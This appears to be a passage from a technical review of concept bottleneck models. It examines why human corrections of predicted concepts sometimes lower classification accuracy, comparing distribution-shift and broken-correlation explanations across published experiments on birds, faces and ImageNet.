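Plateaus in accuracy can also have a harmless cause. In CREAM, broad concepts such as "clothes" connect to narrower concepts such as "tops", and only the narrower ones connect to the classes. On the clothing images, accuracy stops rising once a person has corrected the concepts that connect directly to a class, six in the incomplete version and nine in the complete one. If the person corrects the broad concepts first, the plateau comes at the beginning instead. Kalampalikis and colleagues tried to make corrections to the broad concepts also change the narrower ones, but accuracy still hardly changed until they corrected the narrower ones directly.

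### Curves that keep rising

Many accuracy curves rise as more concepts are corrected. In the digit-addition task of De Santis and colleagues, the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum, with the digits as concepts. Accuracy rose in proportion to the probability of correction for every model they tested, including plain CBMs. Concept accuracy was about 95%, well above its level on the review and face tasks, where the task accuracy of plain CBMs fell. The true digits determine the sum exactly, and one wrong digit almost always makes the predicted sum wrong, so each correction has a good chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one.

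Correcting concepts can raise accuracy even when the concept set is incomplete. On the smile task, CREAM with its side-channel rose from 80.92% to 84.51% after all seven corrections, matching the classifier with true concepts. On CUB, accuracy fell late in the corrections even though the true concepts support perfect accuracy, so a complete set does not guarantee a rise. Conflicting labels within a species did not cause that fall, because Kalampalikis and colleagues prepared the bird labels with the usual majority vote.

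Correcting related concepts together can raise accuracy with fewer corrections. When Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected whole groups of mutually exclusive bird concepts, about 20 group corrections achieved as much as almost 90 individual ones. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train their model to become more accurate as concepts are corrected. They simulate sequences of $T$ corrections and weight the label error at the end of a sequence by $\gamma^T$ relative to the error at the start, with $\gamma\ge 1$. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the objective penalizes mistakes more after a long sequence than after a short one. They report that the model significantly outperformed the other concept models under correction and remained competitive without it.

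## The case that corrections move the model outside its training distribution

In most concept models, the label predictor learns from the network's own concept predictions. Correcting a concept replaces one of those predictions with a value that the label predictor may rarely have received in training. One unusual value may do little harm, but fifty can together produce an input unlike any training example, and a network's output on such inputs can be badly wrong. If this happens, the first corrections should lower accuracy only slightly, and later ones more, which fits the late drops that Kalampalikis and colleagues saw on birds.

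The argument applies to sequential, joint and post-hoc models but not to independent ones, whose label predictors are trained on true concept values. Independent models should therefore gain more from corrections. They did in experiments by Koh and colleagues, but not clearly in those by Laguna and colleagues.

### How the deviations add up

A short calculation shows how quickly ordinary-looking values can add up to an unusual input. Suppose a model has $k$ concept scores that vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance of an input from the mean is the sum of the $k$ squared scores. It averages $k$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k}$. Now set every score to its 95th percentile, 1.645. (The 5th percentile is −1.645, which has the same square, so any mix of "present" and "absent" gives the same answer.) The squared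 distance becomes $1.645^2k\approx 2.71k$, which exceeds the average by

$$\frac{2.71k-k}{\sqrt{2k}}\approx 1.2\sqrt{k}$$

standard deviations. That is 1.2 for one concept, 6 for 25 and nearly 13 for the 112 bird concepts. No single value is remarkable, since one score in ten lies at least this far from the mean. But the chance that 25 independent scores all do so at once is one in $10^{25}$.

After a person corrects $m$ of the $k$ concepts, the average excess is about $1.2\,m/\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations. For the bird model, this is 1.1 after ten corrections and 5.7 after fifty.

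Real concept scores are correlated. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the squared distance still averages $k$, but its standard deviation grows to $\sqrt{2k(1+(k-1)\rho^2)}$, because many scores are often extreme at the same time in training. With 25 concepts and a correlation of 0.5, the excess drops from 6 standard deviations to 2.3. Adding more concepts hardly raises it, since it levels off at $1.2/\rho$, which is 2.4 here.

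The combination of values matters too. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account, and its square also averages $k$. If every pair of 24 scores has a correlation of 0.5, setting all the scores to 1.645 gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 5.2, well below the average of 24. Setting half to 1.645 and half to −1.645 gives 130. A bird's true values should mostly follow the correlations that the model saw in training, so a full set of corrections is probably less unusual than the calculation for independent scores suggests.

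Distance from the training data does not by itself lower accuracy. In an invented example, a linear label predictor subtracts a raven score from a crow score. A slender bill counts slightly for a crow and a wedge-shaped tail counts strongly for a raven, so the difference is $0.5\,b-t$, where $b$ and $t$ are the bill and tail scores. The network usually gives a concept that is present a score of 1, so for a raven with both features the difference is −0.5 and the model correctly answers "raven". If someone confirms the slender bill and the correction procedure sets its score to 3, the difference becomes +0.5 and the answer changes to "crow", even though the network had already predicted the bill correctly. If the person also confirms the tail, the difference becomes −1.5 and the answer is "raven" again, although the scores are now even farther from their usual values.

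In this example, the damage comes from mixing large corrected scores with ordinary ones, and it disappears once every score is on the new scale. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor cannot change a linear predictor's answer, except through its constant terms. For linear label predictors, this explanation therefore fits a dip in accuracy followed by a recovery better than a fall that lasts until the end. With a nonlinear predictor, the same multiplication can change the answer, so accuracy may not recover.

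### Which value to write

The calculation treated each concept's scores as a single bell curve. In a well-trained model they more often form two clusters, one for images that show the concept and one for images that don't. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* bases an objection to the usual correction rules on this. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the score $z_j$ among images with concept value $c_j$ is

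$$p(z_j\mid c_j)=\frac{P(c_j\mid z_j)\,p(z_j)}{P(c_j)}.$$

The useful information is which scores the network actually gives to images that show the concept, and neither inverting the sigmoid nor using percentiles provides it. Inverting the sigmoid uses only $P(c_j\mid z_j)$ to find the score at which the model would be certain of the concept. Percentiles come from the scores of all images, whether or not they show the concept.

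How unusual a percentile value is depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the "present" and "absent" scores form two well-separated normal clusters. For a concept that 10% of images show, the top 5% of all scores is the top half of the "present" cluster, so the 95th percentile falls at that cluster's centre and is an ideal value to write. The 5th percentile falls 1.6 standard deviations below the centre of the "absent" cluster. For a concept that half of the images show, both percentiles lie 1.3 standard deviations beyond the relevant centre. Correcting 25 such concepts, if they are independent, would give an excess of 2.3 standard deviations, measured from the cluster centres, instead of 6. Percentile corrections can therefore be fairly ordinary values when the network separates a concept well, but they are worse when the clusters overlap or the concept is very rare.

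The paper illustrates the mismatch with a toy distribution and does not measure how much accuracy a better value would recover. It proposes a model that avoids the problem, the minimal CBM. An extra training term, with weight $\gamma$, pulls each yes-or-no concept's score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and a correction sets the score to one of the same two values. Plain CBMs sometimes made more errors as more concepts were corrected, while minimal CBMs kept improving, and a larger $\gamma$ brought larger gains when many concepts were corrected. But the extra term also removes leaked information from the scores, and the paper attributes the plain CBMs' errors to leakage, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing leakage from the effect of using correction values that match the training scores.

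Models that pass only 0s and 1s to the label predictor allow a cleaner test, because corrections can only set values that the predictor received routinely in training. The paper reports that two such models, the stochastic CBM and a related model that predicts concepts one after another, responded better to corrections than plain CBMs did, which supports the explanation. However, the stochastic CBM of Kalampalikis and colleagues still lost accuracy under some corrections on the bird data, so unfamiliar individual values cannot explain every drop in accuracy.

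### The same corrections at different strengths

A direct test of the explanation would keep the concepts and their labels fixed and change only how strongly a correction sets them. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model is built on CLIP and has one concept layer for images and one for text. To classify an image, it sets negative concept activations to zero, multiplies the image's activation for each concept by each class name's activation for the same concept, and adds up the five largest products for each class. It then picks the class with the highest total after normalisation. The model therefore has no separately fitted label predictor, although training fits both concept layers to the classification task.

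For each test image, an object detector supplied a list of the concepts present. Shi and colleagues tried three ways of writing that list into the image's concept layer:

- Binary replacement discards all the activations and writes 1 for each listed concept and 0 for the rest.
- Suppression keeps the original activations of the listed concepts and sets all others to 0.
- Addition keeps every activation and adds a fixed amount to the listed ones. The amount is a multiple of $\delta$, the 90th percentile of the positive activations.

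They also ran a shuffled control, which adds $0.5\delta$ to the wrong concepts but keeps the number of concepts per image and the frequency of each concept the same. Collateral damage is the share of originally correct predictions that become wrong.

| Correction | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet errors fixed | ImageNet collateral damage | CUB accuracy | CUB errors fixed | CUB collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
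| None | 81.74% | – | – | 76.46% | – | – |
| Add $0.5\delta$ | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Add $1.0\delta$ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Add $2.0\delta$ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| Binary replacement | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |
| Suppression | 50.73% | 26.96% | 43.96% | 52.50% | 12.03% | 35.04% |
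| Shuffled, add $0.5\delta$ | 81.08% | – | – | 53.54% | – | – |

Stronger additions fixed about as many errors as mild ones, or more, but broke far more correct predictions. Binary replacement continues this trend. Only the relative sizes of an image's activations affect which class the model predicts, and as the added amount grows, the original activations become negligible. The result approaches a vector of equal values for the listed concepts and zeros elsewhere, which is binary replacement. The first five rows of the table run from no correction to an infinitely strong one, and on both data sets accuracy rises and then falls well below its uncorrected level.

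This is good evidence that a correct label can do harm when a procedure adds it to the activations too strongly. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity causes the harm, because a strong addition also obscures any useful information in the original activations. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure of binary replacement partly to a shift in distribution, but also to the loss of activation strengths and to concepts the detector missed. They do not separate these causes.

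Suppression helps separate these explanations because the activations it keeps are the model's own. It still cut ImageNet accuracy by 31 points. When labelling a training image, the detector looked only for concepts associated with the image's class. Shi and colleagues found that deleting the activations of all other concepts raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%. The loss from suppression therefore seems to come from deleting activations for the class's own concepts where the detector found nothing. This suggests that the cause is lost information or missing labels rather than unfamiliar values.

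The same experiment casts some doubt on the gains from mild addition. If the detector labelled the test images in the same way, its list of concepts hints at the correct class, and that hint may have contributed much to the 87.06%.

The shuffled control also complicates the explanation. On ImageNet, adding $0.5\delta$ to the wrong concepts lowered accuracy by less than a point, so a displacement of that size did little harm there even when the corrections were wrong. On CUB, accuracy fell by 23 points. All these tests correct every listed concept at once, so they measure the effect of correction strength but not how deviations build up from one correction to the next.

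### Edited activations that leave the usual range

In an ordinary network with a probe, the setting $\lambda$ controls how far a correction may move the activations. In an appendix, Laguna and colleagues plot a batch of synthetic examples before and after editing, along the two directions in which the activations vary most. At $\lambda=0.2$, the edited activations mostly stayed close to the originals. At 0.4, the distribution shifted visibly, and many edited points fell outside the region the originals occupied.

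Laguna and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 3.2 on the untuned network, using the complete synthetic data and AwA2. On both datasets, corrections raised AUROC and AUPR more when $\lambda$ was higher. If leaving that region were harmful in itself, corrections should have helped less as $\lambda$ increased. The default $\lambda$ of 0.8 is already twice the value at which the shift became visible. The later layers evidently made good use of activations that did not occur in training.

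This is the most direct evidence against a simple version of the explanation, but the plot shows only two directions of a 256-dimensional layer, and edits that look extreme there may still be ordinary in ways that affect the later layers. More importantly, corrections already worked on both data sets. Laguna and colleagues did not report the same test on the chest X-rays, where corrections had no effect, or on the incomplete synthetic data.

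### Training on corrected inputs

If unfamiliar inputs cause the falls in accuracy, training on corrected inputs should prevent them. CEMs already train on such inputs, because RandInt simulates corrections during training. In the original CEM paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the probability of a simulated correction on the bird data. Higher probabilities slightly lowered accuracy when no concepts were corrected, but made corrections much more effective. The benefit levelled off at around 0.25, the value they adopted. CEMs trained with RandInt also outperformed plain CBMs after a person had set a large share of the concepts, for example on CelebA.

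However, RandInt rarely trains the label predictor on inputs that are close to fully corrected. With 112 bird concepts, it replaces 28 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so even a training example with half of the concepts replaced would be extremely rare. With the six CelebA concepts, it replaces all six about once in 4,096 examples, which happens many times over 200 passes through the data. If the benefit depended on training with similar numbers of replaced concepts, it should fade on birds soon after a quarter of the concepts are replaced.

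In practice the gap is smaller than these counts suggest. When a CEM is confident and right about a concept, replacing its probability with the true value changes almost nothing. Since CEMs get most bird concepts right, a fully corrected input may differ from an uncorrected one in only a few places. A correction also selects a vector that the network computed, which is close to what the label predictor receives whenever the network is confident. This may partly explain why there is so little evidence that corrections lower CEMs' accuracy on ordinary inputs.

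RandInt also changes what the vectors learn. When it sets a concept to its true value, the label loss updates only the matching vector, "present" or "absent". Without RandInt, the label loss updates both vectors, each in proportion to its share of the mixture. RandInt may therefore help by making the two vectors more distinct and making the label predictor depend more on which one it receives, whether or not unfamiliar inputs were a problem.

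Plain CBMs did not benefit from RandInt. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw no comparable improvement when they used it to train their other models, and the plain CBMs of De Santis and colleagues declined slightly on reviews and faces even with it. RandInt may even harm a plain CBM when the concept set is incomplete. It makes the model rely less on leakage to make up for missing concepts, which should lower accuracy before any correction, and it cannot raise the limit that the true concepts set on accuracy after a full correction.

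#### Fine-tuning on edited activations

For ordinary networks, Laguna and colleagues turn the usefulness of corrections into a training objective. They define a model's intervenability as its average label loss before a correction minus its average label loss after it, so a larger value means that corrections help more. Increasing this difference alone could simply make the uncorrected predictions worse. They therefore combine it with the ordinary label loss, which gives

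$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\,L_y(f(z),y)+\beta\,L_y(f(z'),y)\big].$$

Here $f$ stands for the layers above the edited one, $z$ and $z'$ are the activations before and after editing, and $L_y$ is the label loss. The experiments use $\beta=1$, which leaves only the loss after correction. Retraining this way made corrections useful on the chest X-rays. The lower layers and the probe stay fixed, so the edits do not change during training.

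Fine-tuning needed few labelled examples. On the complete synthetic data, corrections still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues cut the fine-tuning set to 0.5% of its original size, or about 50 examples.

Training a network only on edited activations mostly did not make it worse on unedited ones. Without any corrections, AUROC on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.789 to 0.808, and the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved from 0.444 to 0.314. AUROC was unchanged on AwA2, slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (0.873 against 0.879) and visibly lower on CUB.

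Laguna and colleagues also trained the network to predict concepts and labels together, using the same concept labels but no edited activations. On the incomplete synthetic data and the X-rays, this was less effective than training on edits, or even harmful, so the method's benefit evidently does not come from the concept labels alone.

The other comparison is the strongest evidence for the explanation. On AwA2, edits limited by cosine distance slightly lowered the untuned network's AUROC, but after fine-tuning with cosine distance, the same kind of edits greatly improved performance. The concepts, the true values and the editing rule were the same in both cases, and only the layers that received the edited activations had changed.

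Fine-tuning makes edited activations familiar to the network and also trains its later layers to use the concept information in them. On the X-rays, the second effect is probably more important. The untuned network's curve was flat, which suggests that the later layers largely ignored the edits, whereas unfamiliar inputs should have disturbed the predictions. The experiments do not include a control that fine-tunes the network on equally large edits with shuffled concept values, which would have helped to tell the two effects apart.

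### When the inputs have already shifted

The explanation assumes that the concept layer resembles the training data before correction and that corrections make it less similar. With unusual inputs, such as noisy photographs, corrections can instead make it more similar. Suppose that noise shifts each of the standard normal scores in the earlier calculation by three standard deviations. An uncorrected score then contributes an average of $1+3^2=10$ to the squared distance from the training mean, whereas a corrected score contributes only 2.71. Each correction therefore reduces the squared distance on average, as it does whenever the noise shifts scores by more than about 1.3 standard deviations.

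Noise might instead lower the network's confidence in every concept, so that all the scores are near zero. The squared distance is then far below its usual value of $k$. Corrections raise it to $k$ once a person has corrected about 37% of the concepts, and further corrections make it unusually large.

In a plain CBM, correcting every concept gives the label predictor the same input for a clean photograph and a noisy version of it, so the final prediction is also the same. If accuracy after full correction is 70% on clean photographs, it is also 70% on their noisy versions. Full correction could therefore lower accuracy from 75% to 70% on the clean photographs and raise it from 20% to 70% on the noisy ones.

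Corrections therefore do not always move a model away from its training data, and whether they do depends on how close the model was to that data before the correction. Distribution shift can still explain drops in accuracy on ordinary photographs, where most of the reported drops occurred. CEMs have a different problem with noisy photographs, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later named leakage poisoning. A correction selects a vector that the network computed from the noisy photograph, so the label predictor's input can remain unfamiliar even after a person has corrected every concept.

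## The case that partial corrections break learned correlations between concepts

Correcting one concept can do harm if the new value conflicts with those left uncorrected. Birds with a black crown usually have a black nape, so a label predictor trained on such birds learns to classify them when the two concepts agree. If a person corrects the crown but leaves a wrong value for the nape, the label predictor receives a pair of values that never appeared together in training, although each was common there. On this view, a half-corrected model is more at risk than an uncorrected or fully corrected one, because true values fit together and the network's own predictions mostly do too, even when they are wrong, but a mix of the two may not.

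### Two concepts that always agree

Suppose two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, have the same value in every training example. A label predictor computes the score $3c_1-2c_2-0.5$ and predicts class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. When both concepts equal $p$, the score is $p-0.5$, so the predictor chooses A whenever $p$ is above 0.5. This rule fits all the training data, and the predictor's outputs on that data don't reveal that it treats $c_2$ as evidence against class A.

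Now take an image of class A in which both concepts are present. The network gives each of them a value of 0.8.

| Concepts corrected | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A (right) |
| Only $c_2$ | 0.8 | 1 | −0.1 | B (wrong) |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | A (right) |
| Only $c_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | A (right) |

If a person corrects $c_2$ first, the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right, even though every value the person entered was true. If the person corrects $c_1$ first, the answer stays right throughout.

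Whether this shows up in an average curve depends on how confident the network is. For images of class A, correcting $c_1$ first always gives the right answer, while correcting $c_2$ first gives it only if $p$ is above 0.83. Suppose $p$ is above 0.5 for 90% of these images and above 0.83 for half of them, and people pick the first concept at random. Accuracy then starts at 90%, drops to 75% after one correction and reaches 100% after two. If $p$ is instead above 0.83 for 85% of the images, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5% to 100%. Corrections are unlikely to lower the accuracy of a confident network that is usually right, because most of them barely change its values.

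It is less clear that a real model would learn such weights. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data equally well, and with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 no true correction could do harm. When two inputs are always equal, gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount at each step, so the gap between the weights stays as it was at the start of training. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the gap. For training to produce 3 and −2, the difference between the two concepts would have to be useful for prediction. It could be useful if the predicted scores disagreed slightly and the disagreements carried information about the label, so concepts that nearly always agree are more dangerous than concepts that always agree.

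Training on partly corrected inputs should also discourage these weights, because with RandInt the label predictor would train on the pairs (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), both labelled A. But the plain CBMs that De Santis and colleagues trained with RandInt still lost a little accuracy on restaurant reviews and faces, which this explanation does not easily account for.

### Correcting whole groups

The simplest way to avoid a mismatch is to correct related concepts together. Suppose a network predicts 0.7 for brown wings and 0.2 for black wings. If someone raises black to 1 and leaves brown at 0.7, the label predictor receives high values for both colors. It never saw that combination in training if at most one of the colors could be present in each example.

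Correcting concepts one at a time, in random order, often leaves a group of related concepts with both corrected and uncorrected values. In the work of Kalampalikis and colleagues, the 112 bird concepts form 27 groups of about four concepts each. If a person corrects half of all the concepts at random, a group of four has about an 88% chance of being mixed in this way. If they correct 80%, the chance is still 59%. If these mixtures do much damage, correcting whole groups should give clearly higher accuracy than correcting single concepts, even when the same number of concepts is corrected.

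In CREAM, group corrections and single corrections needed the same or nearly the same number of true values to reach the same accuracy. On the bird data, about 20 group corrections matched the accuracy of almost 90 single ones, and those groups cover about 83 concepts on average. On the incomplete version of the clothing images, one group correction covering six concepts matched six single corrections. On the complete version, two group corrections covering nine concepts in total matched nine single ones. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe the benefit as the same gain for less human effort.

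This compares one point on each curve, in one model, so it can't rule out a loss of accuracy elsewhere. Granularity does matter for other reasons. Shin and colleagues found that the advantage of an informed intervention policy varies considerably with granularity.

### Realigning the other concepts

Groups cover only the relations someone listed in advance. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, let a network learn the rest. They argue that corrections help less than they could because concept models treat concepts independently, so correcting the prediction for a white wing doesn't change the prediction for a white belly.

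To address this, Singhi and colleagues add a small network that runs after each correction. It takes the whole concept vector, with true values for the corrected concepts and the original predictions for the others, and produces new values for all of them. The procedure then restores the person's values, so that the network can't overwrite them, and passes the result to the label predictor. They train the network by simulating sequences of corrections on the training data and minimising the error in the concepts, averaged over all the steps. The original concept model can stay frozen throughout.

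Singhi and colleagues report that realignment can cut the number of corrections needed to reach a target concept loss on AwA2 by over 70%. The reduction for label accuracy is smaller, at roughly a third.

| Target, for a sequential CBM | Corrections without realignment | Corrections with realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: a tenth of the initial concept loss | 23 | 11 |
| Birds: 93.9% label accuracy | about 24 | about 16 |
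| AwA2: a tenth of the initial concept loss | more than 60 | about 16 |
| AwA2: 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |

Each bird correction in the table already covers a whole group, so the reduction in corrections there comes from relations between groups, such as breast colour and belly colour. In one example, after four corrections the realigned model correctly identified a groove-billed ani, a black bird of the cuckoo family, while the original model still predicted "red-winged blackbird". Singhi and colleagues ran four kinds of model three times on each of three data sets, and realignment increased the area under the accuracy curve in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception was a CEM on AwA2 that was already almost perfect. On CelebA the gains were small, probably because the eight concepts provide little information about the label there. Even with all eight corrected, the sequential CBM's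 accuracy was below 38%.

These results support the view in one respect. Realignment computes its output from the same concept vector that the label predictor would otherwise receive, so it can't add information about the photograph. If the frozen label predictor does better with the realigned vector, it must have been using the mixed one poorly.

But a good part of realignment's benefit comes from not asking a person about concepts that earlier answers have already settled. In their main experiments, Singhi and colleagues corrected the concept whose realigned probability was closest to 0.5. When they chose concepts from the original predictions instead and still passed realigned values to the label predictor, realignment helped much less.

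Their figures also contain a comparison that counts against the view. The sequential and independent CBMs share one concept predictor and differ only in the label predictor. Dividing the areas under the bird curves by the 28 corrections gives the average accuracy over each curve:

- 87.9% for the sequential model
- 89.7% for the sequential model with realignment
- 94.8% for the independent model without realignment

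Corrections raised the independent model's accuracy far more than realignment could raise the sequential model's, even though partial corrections should disrupt the independent label predictor more. That predictor trains only on true concept values, and every bird of a species has the same values in this data set, so its training data contain at most 200 combinations. Almost any mixture of true and predicted values will differ from all of them.

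The independent model leads the sequential one by an average of 6.9 points over the curve. At the end of the curve, where all the values are true, the sequential model reaches 93.9%, so the independent model can be at most 6.1 points ahead there and must have been further ahead at some earlier point. On these data, training the label predictor on true values evidently mattered more than giving it values that fitted together.

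### A learned covariance

In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) propose a model that updates related concepts when a person corrects one. In their example, the network gets a yellow warbler's primary colour wrong. If a person corrects it to yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown should rise too, and with it the score for yellow warbler. In a plain CBM, the prediction for the crown doesn't change.

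A stochastic CBM predicts a whole distribution over the concepts' raw scores. For an input $x$, the scores $\eta$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and covariance $\Sigma(x)$. The mean plays the part of an ordinary prediction, and the covariance describes which scores tend to be high or low together. Suppose that a person corrects the concepts in a set $S$, which gives them the scores $\eta'_S$. The remaining concepts $R$ then follow the conditional distribution

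$$\eta_R\mid x,\eta'_S\sim\mathcal N(\bar\mu,\bar\Sigma),$$

$$\bar\mu=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta'_S-\mu_S),\qquad \bar\Sigma=\Sigma_{RR}-\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}.$$

The difference $\eta'_S-\mu_S$ is how far the correction is from the model's prediction. The matrix in front of it converts this difference into a shift for each of the other concepts, which is large for concepts closely correlated with the corrected ones and zero for unrelated ones. The correction also makes the remaining concepts less uncertain, as the second formula shows. The model samples 0s and 1s for them from the new distribution, sets each corrected concept to 0 or 1, and averages the label predictions over many samples.

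In the two-concept example, this removes the dip. A value of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score of 1.39. Suppose that both scores have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that correcting $c_2$ raises its score by 1.56 to 2.94, a probability of 0.95. The score of $c_1$ then rises by $0.9\times1.56$ to 2.79, a probability of 0.94. With $c_2$ set to 1, the label score is $3\times0.94-2-0.5=0.32$, and the answer stays right. A correlation of only 0.15 would have been enough to keep it right.

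Vandenhirtz and colleagues offer two versions of the covariance. In the flexible version, the model predicts a new matrix for each input. In the other, it learns a single global matrix. To keep the model from picking up accidental correlations, they penalise the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$, each of which is zero when the two corresponding concepts are independent given all the others.

The update makes $\eta'_S$ harder to choose than it is in a plain CBM. Suppose the network correctly gives "yellow crown" a score of 4, and the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores is 3. When a person confirms the crown, the percentile rule lowers its score to 3, and the update then lowers every positively correlated concept as well, so a correct answer moves those concepts in the wrong direction. A very large shift is also harmful, because it would outweigh what the network predicted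 for the other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore look for the scores that make the true values most likely, while requiring that each score move in the right direction and that together they stay inside a confidence region around the prediction. For a single concept and a 95% region, this means a move of 1.96 standard deviations. They note that the percentile rule also works for stochastic CBMs.

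#### Adding the covariance afterwards

They report that stochastic CBMs respond significantly better to corrections than earlier models. But all parts of a stochastic CBM are trained together, so its label predictor differs from that of a plain CBM. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison by freezing a finished CBM that passes 0s and 1s to its label predictor, then training only a covariance on top. In a second variant, random concepts are corrected while the covariance trains.

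| Model, on birds | Accuracy without corrections | Area under the accuracy curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Stochastic CBM | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
| Post-hoc stochastic CBM | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s, after the CBM |
| The same, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s, after the CBM |

The plain CBM and its post-hoc version share a label predictor trained on 0s and 1s, so unfamiliar individual values can't explain the difference between them. The covariance can't provide information about a particular bird either, because these results use one global covariance for every photograph. Adding this covariance reduced the area above the accuracy curve by more than a quarter.

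Label accuracy also rose by a point before any corrections, although concept accuracy did not change. This is plausibly because the plain CBM samples each concept independently, and so often passes on combinations that no bird has, while sampling with the covariance keeps related concepts together. The result is the best evidence in this group of papers that a label predictor depends on combinations of concepts, but it comes from a single data set, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. The simpler post-hoc version also lagged behind the fully trained stochastic CBM for the first few corrections.

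#### Updating a bypass

A bypass can conflict with corrected concepts in the same way. If a residual encodes a yellow crown and a person corrects the crown to black, the residual still encodes yellow. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting the residual variables into the same normal distribution as the concepts, so that a correction shifts them too. This works only if the residual variables are partly correlated with the concepts. If they are independent, a correction doesn't shift them, and if the correlation is too strong, they repeat what the concepts already contain.

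Marcou and colleagues report that their model predicts better than competing models when the concept set is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective. But they also add a training loss that penalises wrong labels after all the concepts have been corrected, so corrections may be effective because of this loss rather than the updates. They also convert corrections into scores using the 5th and 95th percentiles, the rule that can push correlated variables in the wrong direction.

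### When the correlation is the mistake

Updating helps when the bird follows the usual pattern, but it can introduce errors when the bird doesn't. Suppose that the network is unsure whether a bird's main colour is yellow, with a probability of 0.5, and correctly gives "yellow crown" a probability of only 0.3, because the bird has a black cap. A person then confirms that the bird is mainly yellow. With the variances and correlation of the earlier example, the score for the crown rises from −0.85 to 1.80 and its probability rises to 0.86, so a true correction has made a correct prediction wrong. A covariance that depends on the input could learn to change the crown's score less for black-capped birds, but a global one can't.

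The risk is greater when the training data contain a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, object to stochastic CBMs for this reason and arrange the concepts in a causal graph instead. A neural network predicts the concepts at the top of the graph from the input. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that other networks compute for each input. A correction can therefore change only the concepts below it in the graph. In a medical example, correcting "bronchitis" can change "shortness of breath" but not "smoker".

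The causal model's way of handling corrections prevents some false inferences, but it also prevents some good ones. A patient with bronchitis is more likely to be a smoker, and the conditional update of a stochastic CBM would use that correlation. The causal model treats the correction as if someone had given the patient bronchitis, in which case the bronchitis would not be evidence about smoking. But a person who corrects a concept is reporting a fact, and a fact about an effect, such as bronchitis, is evidence about its causes, such as smoking.

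The graph also has to be right. De Felice and colleagues build theirs by running a causal discovery algorithm on the data, then querying a language model ten times about each link whose direction the algorithm leaves undecided. On Sachs, a benchmark with 17 true links, the algorithm alone made 17 mistakes, and adding the language model reduced them to 7. On Hailfinder, a weather benchmark with 66 links, there were 22 mistakes with or without the language model.

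De Felice and colleagues test the protection on coloured handwritten digits, which the model has to classify as odd or even. All the odd digits are green in training, and all the even ones are green in testing. The discovery algorithm linked colour to the answer, and the language model removed the link. When the researchers corrected the digit itself, the causal model gave the right answer about 90% of the time and improved more than any other model, including the stochastic CBM, because the others had learned to rely on colour. Correcting the colour had no effect on accuracy in any model. The experiment therefore shows that a learned shortcut can weaken a useful correction, but it doesn't show the harm that the objection describes, in which setting one concept to its true value makes the prediction of another worse.

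The causal model's main result is also hard to compare with the others. De Felice and colleagues correct concepts level by level, from the top of the graph down, and report average accuracy over all the variables further down, of which the label is only one. The average can therefore rise a good deal while accuracy on the label hardly changes. Kalampalikis and colleagues measured accuracy on the label alone, and found that the causal model's accuracy on faces barely changed over the first few corrections. Passing corrections down the graph in CREAM did little for accuracy either. Kalampalikis and colleagues attribute this partly to numerical problems in their method, and partly to the model predicting each narrow concept mostly from its own features and hardly at all from the broader concept above it.

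### A missed benefit or a harm

All of these methods make accuracy rise faster, but this does not show that broken correlations were holding it back. Accuracy could also rise slowly because the label predictor does not use what a correction implies about the uncorrected concepts. A linear label predictor adds up a fixed contribution from each concept. When a person says that a bird is mainly yellow, the predictor adds the contribution for yellow but does not adjust the contribution from the crown's color. Updating the uncorrected concepts supplies that adjustment, so it would make accuracy rise faster even if partial corrections never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

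The published curves look more like the second case. The sequential CBMs of Singhi and colleagues and the plain CBM of Hoffmann and colleagues became more accurate with corrections even without updating. These experiments can explain why accuracy rises slowly, but none shows updating turning a falling curve into a rising one. Singhi and colleagues do mention that corrections sometimes hurt accuracy, but they repeat Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' explanation that training gives the model no incentive to do well after a correction.

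Updating also can't prevent an accuracy loss that remains after a person has corrected every concept, such as the plain CBM's 31-point loss on clothing images. At that point, no uncorrected values are left to update or to conflict with the corrected ones.

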